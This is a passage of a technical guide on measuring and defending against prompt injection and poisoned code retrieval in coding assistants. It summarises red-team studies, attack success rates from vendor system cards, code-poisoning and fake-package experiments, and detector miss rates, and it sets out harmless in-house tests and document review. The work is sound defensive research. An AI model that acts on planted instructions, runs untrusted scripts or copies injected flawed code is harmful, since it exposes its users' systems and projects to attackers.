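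The software around the model also seems to affect the attack success rate. On the test-running task without added instructions, GPT-5.4 had a rate of 44.7% in Codex and 13.1% in OpenCode, another coding assistant. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 12.2%. Some of that gap may reflect tasks the assistants didn't finish. The paper's inventory of runs without added instructions lists 236 completed tasks out of 641 for Codex, 131 out of 636 for OpenCode and none out of 610 for Claude Code. These counts may be wrong, because zero is hard to believe for a working assistant, and elsewhere the paper gives Codex a completion rate of 64.3% in the same setting, not the 36.8% these counts imply. Until this is resolved, the comparison between assistants is weaker than the comparison between tasks.

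CIPR also measures something slightly different from how often an assistant obeys documents. Zhu and colleagues planted scripts in project files, not directions in an index. A poisoned test file runs as an ordinary program, so the model didn't have to follow any text. Codex also worked without asking anyone for approval. The 45.5% is how often an unsupervised assistant ran untrusted code while doing what its user asked, so it can't be used as the rate at which an assistant obeys a wiki page.

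### Tests with rule files

AIShellJack, an automated test first reported in 2025, checks whether a coding assistant acts on instructions in a file it reads. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The software loads a poisoned file of coding rules, gives the assistant a normal task in one of five real projects and records the commands the assistant executes. The 314 attacks cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Success rates ranged from 41% to 84% and were similar across programming languages.

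Those rates are for Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot 1.102, with models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They are more than a year old, and both the assistants and the models have changed since. A rule file is a kind of instruction file, which makes it the best place for an attack. The same text in a ticket would probably succeed less often, but AIShellJack can't show how much less.

The test needs to check the files the assistant writes as well as the commands it runs. Liu and colleagues found that removing the assistant's terminal did not fully stop the attacks, because the assistant could write the unwanted command into source code that a developer would later execute. A tester who records only commands would count such a run as safe.

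### What developers report about their own models

Companies publish their own injection figures in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. These figures are much more recent than AIShellJack's, and some are far lower. They come from two kinds of test.

The first uses a fixed set of attacks. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people write injections against leading models, and it collects the attacks that work on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives results for 1,130 such attacks in 28 scenarios. The scenarios cover coding, other tool use, and graphical interfaces, where the model reads the screen and clicks. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as of that July, the figures were 3.1%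 and 20.0%.

The second kind of test uses an automated attacker, such as Gray Swan's Shade, that refines its attacks based on how models respond. Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then runs it against new Claude models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each one. Gray Swan has since built a stronger version, with longer training and more varied attacks.

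Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes results from all three tests. By then Gray Swan had enlarged the fixed set to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The figures below are for models with extended reasoning on and without the injection filters that Anthropic adds to many of its products.

| Model | Fixed attacks: at least one success in 15 attempts | First adaptive attacker: share of attempts that succeeded | Stronger adaptive attacker: share of attempts that succeeded |
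|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 86.87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 56.87% |

The safest model in this table depends on the attack. Fable 5.1 does best against the fixed attacks and the stronger adaptive attacker, and Opus 5 does best against the first adaptive attacker. Claude Sonnet 5, which is not in the table, did worse than Opus 5 on the fixed attacks in July, at 5.9% over 15 attempts, but in September the stronger adaptive attacker succeeded against it in only 19.47% of attempts.

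The figure for a single model also changes when the test changes. Opus 5 went from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September on nominally the same benchmark, after Gray Swan added attacks and scenarios. Anthropic also ran the test differently in September, leaving on the classifiers that block risky requests about cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

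That substitution makes the adaptive results hard to interpret. Against the first adaptive attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, so the 9.26% mostly reflects Opus 4.8's behavior. Against the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64%, and no attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those requests may have been easier to resist, however, because the classifier had already removed the ones that looked most like hacking. The combined figure is the relevant one for users, since the same substitution happens in the product.

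Comparisons between companies are also difficult because Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tests other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Models that took part in the competitions tend to score worse because people wrote some of the attacks specifically for them, so Anthropic now leaves those models out. An average across different kinds of tasks is also of little use to a coding team. Over 15 attempts with the fixed attacks, Fable 5.1 had an attack success rate of 0.3% in coding and 4.1% in graphical interfaces.

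#### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Against Fable 5.1 in coding, an attacker with 15 attempts from the fixed set succeeded 0.3% of the time, while the stronger adaptive attacker succeeded in more than half of its individual attempts. Testing with a fixed set shows whether attacks that worked on other models still work on this one. A new model can resist those attacks and remain open to ones that nobody had thought of when the set was made, which is why Anthropic warns that fixed sets can give a false sense of security. Testing with an adaptive attacker shows what happens when someone has practised on the exact scenarios in the test.

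Anthropic considers the adaptive tests deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking and repeated attempts make detection more likely. The first reason is fair for a private system but weaker for a popular coding assistant, which an attacker can install and practice against. The second is weaker for documents, because an attacker can plant text on a public page once, and every assistant that reads it is a new attempt. If 1,000 assistants read the page and each has a 0.2% chance of following the planted instructions, the attacker can expect two successes.

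Anthropic's injection probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them, cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 56.87% to 12.80% for Fable 5.1 and from 90.93% to 18.21% for Opus 5. Even with the probes on, the attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and in all 40 against Opus 5. The coding results don't include a second classifier, now on by default in Claude Code, that blocks dangerous tool calls. A team's own assistant may therefore do better than any of these figures, and the team can only find out by testing it with its usual safeguards on.

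The figures also become outdated quickly. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the next version of Fable came out on 9 November, ten weeks after Fable 5.1.

### Reading small samples and repeated attempts

Opus added the fake package to requirements.txt in 0 of 80 runs, but that doesn't mean that it never would. If the true rate is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is

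(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 3.7% and n at 80, this comes to about 5%, so a model that fails once in every 27 runs on average would still have no failures in 80 runs about one time in twenty. By the conventional 5% cut-off, the result therefore rules out only failure rates above roughly 4%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs, which gives 3/80, or 3.75%. A single cell of Shmueli's experiment has only ten runs, so even zero failures would be compatible with a true rate of about 26%. With the Stripe guide, Sonnet added the package in 0 of 10 runs at the second-highest effort level and in 3 of 10 at the highest, but with so few runs, this difference doesn't show that more effort made it worse.

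Nor do 80 clean runs with two documents say much about a third document. The calculation covers only further runs of the same kind.

The next calculation concerns an attacker who tries more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For Opus 5 in July, the single-attempt rate p was 0.2%, so 15 independent attempts would give 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%. Anthropic reported 2.0%. Rounding doesn't quite explain the difference, because even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. The gap is wider for GPT-5.6 Sol, where a single-attempt rate of 3.1% would give about 38%, but the reported figure was 20.0%.

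Repeated attempts succeed less often than the formula predicts because they aren't independent. Suppose that an attack works half the time in 4 scenarios out of 100 and never works in the other 96. A single attempt in a random scenario succeeds 2% of the time. The formula would predict a 26% chance of at least one success after 15 attempts in the same scenario. The real figure is just under 4%, because 15 attempts are almost certain to produce a success in the 4 vulnerable scenarios but can't produce one in the rest.

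An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, is a more extreme case. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on it in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and that the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached 78.6% after about eight. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

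An assistant with a low failure rate over many attempts may still fail almost every time in a few situations. A team will usually learn more from testing ten different documents ten times each than from testing one document a hundred times.

### Running a harmless test

To adapt Shmueli's method, a team needs only a copy of the project and the index, a container with no real passwords and no outside access except to the model, and a harmless marker. An empty file with a long random name works well because nobody would create it by accident and a script can find it. A made-up package name is a worse choice outside a sealed environment, since a stranger could register it.

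The booking team decided that its assistant may follow instructions in a wiki page only when a developer names the page. To test this, the team adds a page on a relevant subject to the copied index and includes in it a plain request to create the marker file. It then gives the assistant a normal task that makes the search return the page. The team doesn't need to disguise the request, because it is testing how its own assistant treats an ordinary direction from a source without authority, and specialists already test models against skilled attackers. After the last run, the team deletes the copied index so that the page can't end up in the real one.

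#### Control runs

The team needs control runs to interpret the results. One set uses the same page and task but leaves out the request. These runs show how often the assistant finishes the task normally and how often it warns about a harmless page.

In a few control runs, a developer asks for the marker file directly. If it doesn't appear then, the problem is in the permissions or the detection script, and the file's absence in the main test wouldn't show that the assistant ignored the document's directions.

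The team should also check that the assistant still follows documents that have authority. When the developer names the migration guide, the assistant should follow its instruction to run the formatter. Without this check, a rule that makes the assistant ignore all documentation would get a perfect score.

#### Counting the results

Suppose that the team does 100 runs and the log shows that the page reached the assistant in 90 of them. The other ten say nothing about obedience and drop out of the count. The 90 might divide like this:

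| | Warned the user | Did not warn |
|---|---|---|
| Created the file | 4 | 3 |
| Did not create the file | 50 | 33 |

The attack success rate is 7 out of 90, or 7.8%, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. The alert rate is 54 out of 90, or 60%. During the day, a developer might notice the four warnings and delete the file, but nobody reads them at night, so all seven count as failures for the unattended job. The 33 runs in the last cell are ambiguous, since the assistant may have recognized the request as outside its task or may just have stopped early. The control runs help distinguish these explanations because they show how much work the assistant normally does.

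If the assistant needs approval to create the file, the team should record separately whether it asked to create the file and whether the file was created. A blocked request means the permission settings worked, but the model still followed the instruction on the page.

The team should repeat the test with the tasks it delegates to the assistant, including running tests, and with every source marked "no". About 60 clean runs are enough to rule out a failure rate above 5%, and about 300 to rule out one above 1%. The larger number may be worthwhile for the nightly job because it runs unsupervised. A separate test is needed to check whether the assistant copies vulnerable code from a page.

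#### Repeating the test

A test result applies only to the set-up that produced it, so the team should rerun the test whenever the model, the assistant, its instruction file or its permissions change. Each record should include the exact model version and all the settings. Even specialists at Gray Swan found that some runs they had labelled "without thinking" had used extended reasoning because a default setting had changed.

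A small difference between two rounds may be due to chance, such as a fall in the booking team's count from 7 in 90 to 2 in 90 after an upgrade. Before giving the nightly job more freedom because of that improvement, the team should run both versions more times, using several new pages.

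## Test whether it copies unsafe code from retrieved examples

An assistant that ignores every instruction in a document may still copy unsafe code from it. Suppose a developer on the booking team asks for a function that finds a customer's reservations by surname. The search returns an old function that does nearly the same job but pastes the surname straight into the database command. The assistant adapts it, and the new function has the same flaw. The marker-file test can't detect this, because the old function contains no instruction.

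The flaw is SQL injection, the website weakness that parameterised queries prevent. Security researchers sort such flaws into numbered weakness classes using a public list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), so they can count the same mistake across programs and languages. MITRE's *CWE-89* covers SQL injection, which came second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025).

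### One flawed example for each request

In February 2025, Lin and colleagues measured how often models copy such flaws. They used 12,053 real functions in C, C++, Java and Python, each with a flawed and a repaired version. The clean knowledge base held only the repaired versions. For each function, a model received a description of the task and one retrieved example, and wrote code. Another language model judged whether that code was vulnerable.

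The researchers poisoned the knowledge base in two ways. In the first, the attacker can predict the request and adds the flawed function that best matches it. In the second, the attacker can't predict requests and adds about 2,400 flawed versions of common functions, equal to 20% of the knowledge base. The table shows how much of each model's output was vulnerable when an embedding model retrieved the examples.

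| Model | Clean knowledge base | One flawed example, request known | 20% added, requests unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18% | 34% | 28% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 29% | 48% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 25% | 44% | 32% |

The paper's best-known result is that a single poisoned example per request can leave 48% of CodeLlama's output vulnerable. The researchers chose a new flawed function for each request, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of any one function across all requests. With a clean knowledge base, 29% of the output was vulnerable, so the poisoned examples added 19 percentage points. In the second scenario, the 2,400 functions added only 7 points.

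The search method made a large difference. When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the request, one flawed example added only 3 to 6 points, depending on the model. BM25 returned the flawed example for 5% of requests, while the embedding search returned it for 38%. BM25 did so less often because it was worse at finding relevant code, not because it is safer by design. It put the right function first in 14% of searches, against 79% for the embedding search. A team that improves its search will also retrieve more of the flawed examples in its index.

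People who checked samples of the judge's verdicts by hand agreed with 72% to 84% of them, depending on the language. The absolute rates are therefore rough, but the differences between the clean and poisoned runs are more reliable because the same judge assessed both.

### A few entries aimed at expected requests

In *CodePoisonRAG* (September 2026), Gadey and colleagues added 85 flawed functions to a clean collection, so that 0.7% of the entries were flawed. Each flawed function matched a programming request that an attacker might expect and contained one of ten chosen weaknesses. For all 85 requests, the search placed the matching function among the top three results, which went into the prompt. An attack counted as successful if the model's code then contained the chosen weakness.

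| Model | Success without security guidance | Success with security guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 of 85 (80%) | 34 of 85 (40%) |
| Code Llama 13B | 79 of 85 (93%) | 60 of 85 (71%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 of 85 (80%) | 51 of 85 (60%) |

The guidance came from CodeGuarder, a defence described below. None of the three models tested is close to the models that power today's leading coding assistants. Code Llama dates from 2023 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 from 2024. Qwen 3.5 is newer, but the version tested has only 9 billion parameters. The researchers ran all three on one laptop.

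For Code Llama, the researchers also ran a control that replaced each flawed entry with its repaired version. The model still produced the chosen weakness in 25 of 85 cases (29%), so poisoning accounts for about 64 of the 93 percentage points. The paper has no such control for the other two models.

The results also depend on the judge. The main judge, a model called GLM-5.1, found the weakness in 68 of Qwen's 85 answers without guidance, but a second judge found it in all 85. Rewording the requests made little difference. The search still returned every matching entry, and Code Llama reproduced the weakness 78 times.

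### Why a tiny share of the collection can matter

To affect the output, a flawed entry must first reach the prompt, and the model must then copy it. Let r be the chance that the search returns the entry, and c the chance that the output has the flaw when it does. The share of output affected is

r × c

Some of that output would have been flawed anyway. If b is the chance of the same flaw without the entry, the increase that the entry causes is

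r × (c − b)

For Code Llama, r was 85/85 and c was 79/85, so r × c is 93%. Subtracting b, which was 25/85 (29%), gives an increase of 64 percentage points.

Gadey and colleagues also tried 50 tasks that the attacker had not anticipated. The search returned one of the 85 flawed entries for 8 of the tasks, and 6 of those 8 outputs were vulnerable:

8/50 × 6/8 = 6/50 = 12%

These tasks had no clean run. If b was again about 29%, the increase would be 16% × (75% − 29%), or roughly 7 points. Eight cases are too few for a precise figure, but the chance of copying was high even when the attacker hadn't planned for the task.

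Neither formula includes the flawed entries' share of the collection. If the search had picked three entries at random, the chance of getting at least one flawed entry would have been 1 − (1 − 0.007)³, or about 2%. In the experiments it was 16% for unanticipated tasks and 100% for anticipated ones, because a search picks entries by subject. Whether it picks a particular entry depends mostly on the few others on the same subject, however large the rest of the collection is.

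For instance, the booking team may have 5,000 indexed functions, of which one, the surname search, is unsafe. If the team makes 200 requests a month, retrieval returns that function for 10 of them, and the assistant copies the flaw half the time, then 5 of the 200 requests, or 2.5%, produce vulnerable code, even though the function is only 0.02% of the index.

The formula doesn't explain every published result. In the BM25 experiment, one flawed example raised CodeLlama's rate by 6 points, although the search returned it for only 5% of requests. Copying it every time would have added at most 5 points, so part of the rise must have another cause, which Lin and colleagues don't identify.

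### Adding security guidance to the prompt

CodeGuarder leaves the flawed examples in the knowledge base and gives the model security advice alongside them. Lin, Wang and colleagues built it from a database of past vulnerabilities (*Give LLMs a Security Course*, 2025). For each vulnerability, a language model summarized the code's purpose, the cause of the flaw and the developers' fix.

A model splits each request into smaller tasks, such as allocating memory or copying a string. For each task, the software looks up related past flaws and estimates the task's risk from how often language models make that kind of mistake. It keeps the five riskiest tasks and adds the advice for them to the prompt, with examples of flawed and corrected code.

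The researchers tested CodeGuarder on four models, using a scanner to decide which outputs were secure. With a clean knowledge base and no guidance, an average of 60.8% of outputs passed. Supplying five flawed examples matched to each request reduced that to 50.6%, and adding guidance raised it to 66.5%. The paper reports this 16-point gain as a 31.5% improvement, which is relative. With guidance and a clean knowledge base, 73.1% passed, so the flawed examples still had some effect. About 96% of the flaws the scanner reported were real, but code with flaws it missed counted as secure.

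Guidance also lowered attack success in the CodePoisonRAG tests, but Code Llama still produced the chosen weakness in 71% of cases, compared with 29% in the control without poisoning. The guidance also increased the average response time from 5.2 to 9.2 seconds. CodeGuarder is worth considering, but a team that uses it still has to find and fix the flawed examples.

### Recommended packages

Copied code can also bring in a dependency, a separate package that the program needs. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) poisoned a collection of documentation and counted how often models wrote code that imported an unwanted package. They tested 21 package names on six commercial or large open models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

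The paper's summary gives success rates above 50% for popular Python libraries such as matplotlib and seaborn, which draw charts. Those are the best cases. For matplotlib, one model imported the unwanted package in 68% of answers, but the other five did so in 3% to 27%, and the average for all six was about 26%. For seaborn, the highest rate was 53%, and the reported fractions suggest that this means 8 requests out of 15. Results also varied by language:

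| Language | Lowest rate for any model and package | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 0% | 68% |
| Rust | 6% | 96% |
| JavaScript | 0% | 16% |

In a separate experiment with matplotlib, Ye and colleagues varied the number of poisoned documents. The attack began to succeed more often once they had poisoned about 3% of the documents that mentioned the library, or 0.01% of the whole collection. This again shows that the proportion of poisoned documents within a subject matters more than the proportion within the whole index.

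An import line does no harm until someone installs the package. But when a package is missing, the program usually stops with an error that names it, and a hurried developer or an unattended assistant may install it to clear the error. The six models are also old, all released by early 2025. They received the documents in a single prompt, whereas a current assistant can look up a package before using it.

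### Current models and ordinary flaws

None of these poisoning studies tested a current frontier model. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested current models in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, but the flawed code was in the project itself instead of a poisoned index. In November they reported results for Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3 in Claude Code, and for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. They tested whether the assistants would copy ordinary mistakes they came across while working, with no attempt to deceive them.

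The main experiment used 20 tasks from five real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. For each task, the researchers removed a piece of code where a memory error had once occurred and asked each assistant to write it again. They used two versions of the project, one in which similar code elsewhere included the necessary safety check and one in which it didn't. Each assistant did each task five times per version. A run succeeded if the project compiled and did not crash on an input known to trigger the original error.

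All five assistants did worse when the surrounding code was unsafe, by 25 to 49 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91% to 42%. The task stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that current models still copy flaws. But the test probably overstates the effect on everyday work, because the researchers chose tasks where a known error was possible, similar code existed nearby, and the assistant had to study the project to finish the job.

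In a second experiment, closer to everyday work, three of the assistants wrote a new web service in a folder next to finished services that they had no need to read. Flawed services nearby lowered the share of correct and secure results by 3.4 points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Services whose flaws couldn't occur in the new one had little effect. A team should therefore worry most about unsafe examples of tasks it often gives the assistant.

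The wording of the request also affects the gap. In the C and C++ tasks, telling the assistant to follow the project's structure and style, as many instruction files do, widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. Warning against copying bugs, or asking for good security practice, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points. In the web tasks, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code, so the assistants seem to have relied less on all existing code rather than picking out the bad parts.

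The assistants rarely warned about the flaws in their final messages. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the flaw in 11.8% of its vulnerable results and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three never did. When Sun and colleagues asked three of the assistants to review code they had just written, the assistants identified the flaw about 70% of the time. Asking for a review takes little effort, but it would still miss about 30% of these flaws, and the researchers didn't measure how often the assistants would wrongly flag sound code.

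Unsafe examples are common even where nobody has planted them. Lin, Wang and colleagues examined a widely used collection of open-source code and found that 684 of the 841 Java functions that called a random-number routine relied on weak randomness. Weak randomness is harmless for shuffling photos, but not for creating a password-reset link. Unlike the surname search, such a function may be safe where it is and become dangerous only when an assistant reuses it for another purpose.

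### Comparing code with and without the suspect entries

A filter that searches documents for commands finds nothing in the surname function, because the function is ordinary code. A broader filter can produce too many false alarms. In *EVOMAL* (2026), a study of assistants that save code for later reuse, a classifier designed to detect injected instructions caught the malicious entries but also flagged 47% of the harmless ones. The team therefore has to examine the code the assistant writes.

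The booking team can test this with two copies of its project and index, one containing the suspect function and the other a corrected version. Replacing the function works better than deleting it because the assistant still gets an example of the same job, and only its safety differs. The team has to make the change in both the project files and the index. Otherwise the assistant may find the original by searching the files, and the two copies could give the same result even if the assistant does copy unsafe examples.

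The team then writes about 20 realistic requests in which the flaw could occur and runs each one five times on both copies. The model, instruction file and permissions should match those in daily use, since one line about coding style can change the result. The team should also log whether the suspect function reached the prompt in each run.

Some flaws are easy to test for. If the new code pastes a surname into the database command, a search for O'Brien will usually fail, because the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name. A parameterised query handles the apostrophe correctly. For other flaws, the team can use a static analysis tool, which checks code without running it, or a human reviewer who doesn't know which copy the code came from. As in the marker-file test, the team should also check that the assistant completed the task.

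The results might look like this:

| | Runs | Flawed results |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect function in place, and it reached the prompt | 40 | 24 |
| Suspect function in place, but it did not reach the prompt | 60 | 7 |
| Corrected version in place | 100 | 12 |

With the suspect function in place, 31 of 100 results are flawed, against 12 of 100 with the corrected version, an increase of 19 points. The formula gives the same answer, because r is 40%, c is 24/40, or 60%, and b is 12%:

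40% × (60% − 12%) = 19.2%

If the runs were independent, the true increase could plausibly be from 8 to 30 points. Five runs of the same request tend to resemble each other, so the uncertainty is somewhat larger. The result is enough to justify correcting the function, but 100 runs per copy could easily miss an effect of 3 or 4 points like the one in the web-service experiment.

A team that doesn't suspect a particular entry can start by running its requests with retrieval on and off. If flaws are more common with retrieval on, the team can use the log to find which entries were retrieved in the flawed runs and test those first. If flaws are less common, the index may still contain unsafe code, because good examples for most requests can outweigh a bad one for a few in the total, so the team should also check the results for each request.

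## Review documents before they enter the knowledge base

Review can keep a bad document out of the index, but only if nothing enters the index without approval. A test shows only what the assistant does after the search has returned the document. Many pipelines index documents before anyone approves them, as Cursor does with edited files and the booking team's indexer does nightly with the wiki.

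### A review procedure

The first change is to have the indexer write new and changed documents to a holding area while the assistant keeps searching the last approved version. Deletions should go there too, because removing a warning can change what a page leads the assistant to do. The delay can annoy a developer who has just corrected a mistake. The team can limit the wait to one working day and send overdue pages to a named person rather than straight into the index.

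Holding documents for review works only for indexed copies. In the booking team's inventory, only the wiki is indexed. Nobody can review an error report that the assistant fetches seconds after a stranger sent it. The team could save and review a copy of the library's migration guide, then have the assistant read that copy. Tickets and error reports lose their value if they arrive late, so the team has to rely on other controls for them.

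Reviewers should see the text that the model will receive, which can differ from the page in a browser. A browser hides comments in the page's source, collapses some sections and may show text too small or pale to notice, but the pipeline may extract all of it. Reviewers should therefore check the text after the pipeline has extracted and split it and another model has added any summaries. For a changed page, the review tool should mark the edits and show the chunks around them, because a new sentence can change the meaning of the old one before it.

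Some characters are invisible, but the model still receives them as tokens. Software should remove them before any other step, so that the scanner, the reviewer and the model all get the same text. A few have legitimate uses, such as controlling how letters join in Persian or marking text direction in Hebrew, and teams with documents in those languages can allow those characters. The software should also report how many it removed, because a reviewer should investigate an English installation guide that contained hundreds of them, even after cleaning.

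Next, the software flags passages for the reviewer:

- Directions addressed to an AI assistant. Some documentation has good reason to address assistants, so this is grounds for reading the page closely, not for rejecting it.
- Package names that the project doesn't already use. Looking them up in the public package library would have caught the fake package in Shmueli's experiment, because it didn't exist. It won't catch a package that an attacker has already registered, so the reviewer also needs to see who publishes the package and since when.
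- Shell commands, which are commands for a terminal. Nearly every installation guide contains some, and a list of familiar ones, such as the formatter and the test command, keeps the number of flags down.
- Requests to change AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or the assistant's settings, since these can affect every later session.

Code examples should go through the same static analysis tool as the project's own code, because these flags would not catch an unsafe function.

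The last step is approval, with more effort for documents that could do more harm. For the booking team, the tiers might be:

| Tier | Documents | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Wiki pages edited by one of the eight developers, with no flags | Automatic, and a colleague reads one in twenty afterwards |
| Medium | Wiki pages edited by other employees, and any page with a familiar command | One developer reads the changes and the text around them |
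| High | Pages with an unfamiliar command, a new package, directions to an assistant or a change to an instruction file; all text copied from outside the company | Two developers read the whole text |

Nobody approves their own page in the medium and high tiers. The low tier is a compromise, because someone who takes over a developer's account could add an unflagged page through that tier. Sending every page to two reviewers would prevent that, but the team would probably soon stop reading carefully.

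### Context Hub in March 2026

Context Hub, the documentation collection that Shmueli used in the fake-package experiment, shows how quickly the review work can grow beyond what reviewers can handle. The AI researcher Andrew Ng announced its launch on 6 March in *Anthropic vs. the U.S. Government* (2026), an issue of the newsletter The Batch. A week later, Ng wrote in *Let's Help Agents Share Their Work* (2026) that the collection had grown from under 100 documents to almost 1,000. At ten minutes each, reviewing 900 new documents would take 150 hours, or nearly four people working full time for that week.

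Shmueli audited the project from 20 to 23 March and described the result in *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*. The audit found no checks at any stage between the contributor and the assistant. The project did not verify who contributors were, filter their submissions or check that documents reached users unchanged. Contributors could also label their own documents "official".

Context Hub's maintainers often merged documentation contributions within hours, and some core team members merged their own. Three security contributions from the community remained open without a review. They would have added a content integrity check, fixed a flaw that let requests reach files outside the intended folder, and replaced an identifier derived from the user's hardware. The project assigned a detailed vulnerability report, filed on 12 March, to a core team member who never publicly acknowledged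 it. Context Hub also had no published security contact.

Shmueli makes a competing product, but anyone can check the dates and reviews in the public repository. In SC Media's *New Context Hub service potentially exploitable in AI supply chain attacks*, Shmueli reports seeing no evidence of automated scanning in the repository but adds, "I can't say for certain what happens internally".

*When Documentation Becomes a Weapon* (Bob, 2026), a blog post by an AI agent, reports that the maintainers had merged 58 of 97 closed contributions at the time, but gives no source. We can learn little about the quality of review from this figure. The other 39 contributions were closed without a merge, so there was some filtering, and the count doesn't separate documentation from code. The unreviewed security fixes are better evidence of weak review.

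Ng promised strong safeguards for privacy and security in the letter, which came out before the audit. The project does not appear to have replied to the audit publicly. On 22 April, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *context-hub* (2026), an automated audit of another developer's add-on for Context Hub, rated the add-on a medium risk and listed prompt injection among its warnings. Because the rating applies to the add-on, it is only weak evidence about Context Hub's own review. A team considering Context Hub today should check whether those three contributions are still open and whether the project now scans submissions for commands and unknown packages, as Shmueli recommended.

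The letter also describes plans to let coding agents submit feedback on the documentation, and perhaps someday update it themselves. Every assistant that uses the service would then be a potential contributor, including any that a poisoned document has already influenced. Feedback from agents would need the same review as a stranger's contribution.

### Who or what should do the reviewing

A person can judge whether a request belongs in a document, a task software does badly. Someone who knows payment systems will wonder why a checkout guide contains a request to change the project's instruction file. But people are slow and get tired. Detector studies rarely include human readers, so it is hard to say how many planted directions a careful person would miss. The booking team can measure this by placing a few marker pages from its earlier test in the holding area each month and counting how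 many the reviewers stop. It should delete any they miss before those pages reach the index.

#### Pattern scanners

A pattern scanner searches for fixed words and forms. It is fast, takes little compute, and can show the reviewer which line triggered an alarm. The scanner that Bob describes looks for nine categories, including package installations, hidden comments and changes to settings. It also has a stricter mode for audits, which raises more false alarms. The post gives no error rates.

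Adding a detector to a scanner can increase its false alarms. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tested a scanner on 339 harmless prompts containing words that often occur in attacks. The original scanner flagged three (0.9%), and after the researchers added one more detector, it flagged 13 (3.8%). The expanded scanner also got a perfect score on a set of planted instructions, but the researchers had built that set knowing what their detectors measured, and they warn that it isn't an independent test.

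An attacker can always reword a request, so a list of suspicious phrases will never be complete. The paper describes its tests against adaptive attackers as preliminary. Pattern matching works better on details that are harder to change. An attacker who wants a certain package installed usually has to name it somewhere, and a scanner can compare that name with the project's list regardless of the phrasing around it.

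#### Trained detectors

A trained detector is a model that has learned from examples to estimate the probability that a text contains an attack. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four trained detectors and one general language model on 200 instruction files. Half were harmless files from public repositories, and the other half were the same files with an added instruction to use an unwanted package.

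| Detector | How it decides | Poisoned files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | Small model trained on examples of injection | 100% | 3% |
| PromptGuard | Small model from Meta, also trained on examples | 46% | 5% |
| DataSentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the file | 49% | 16% |
| PIShield | Examines the internal state of a language model as it reads | 21% | 11% |
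| PromptArmor | Asks GPT-5 whether the file contains an injection | 20% | 34% |

ProtectAI's detector had the fewest false alarms, but it caught none of the planted text. The researchers had tuned that text to influence coding assistants, not to evade detectors, so miss rates could be higher against an attacker who tries to avoid detection. But all the planted text came from one attack method, and the detectors may do better on others. Instruction files are also unusually likely to cause false alarms because they consist of directions. A project has only a few such files, so people can read them all.

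A detector trained for the purpose did much better on web pages. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) is a benchmark of 38,675 pairs, each with an attack page and a harmless one, and 32,187 of the pairs come from injections found on real websites. Its small text detector flagged between 1.35% and 7.40% of the harmless pages across three text formats. Because the rate varied by format, it makes sense to test a detector on text in the format the assistant receives.

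A detector's performance can also drop sharply when the attacks change. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set ProtectAI's detector and two sizes of Meta's to each flag about 1% of harmless prompts from an ordinary benchmark. At those settings, the detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. All three usually missed instructions that took over the model's output without using harmful-sounding words, such as a request to answer in another language. They were reacting to alarming content rather than to the presence of a planted instruction.

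Biswas also measured how far off the detectors' scores were when they missed an attack. The severity S is the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the probability of attack that the detector assigned to each text. S stayed between 0.99 and 1.00, so the missed attacks received an average probability of at most 1%. A person who checked only the texts with middling scores would therefore overlook most of them.

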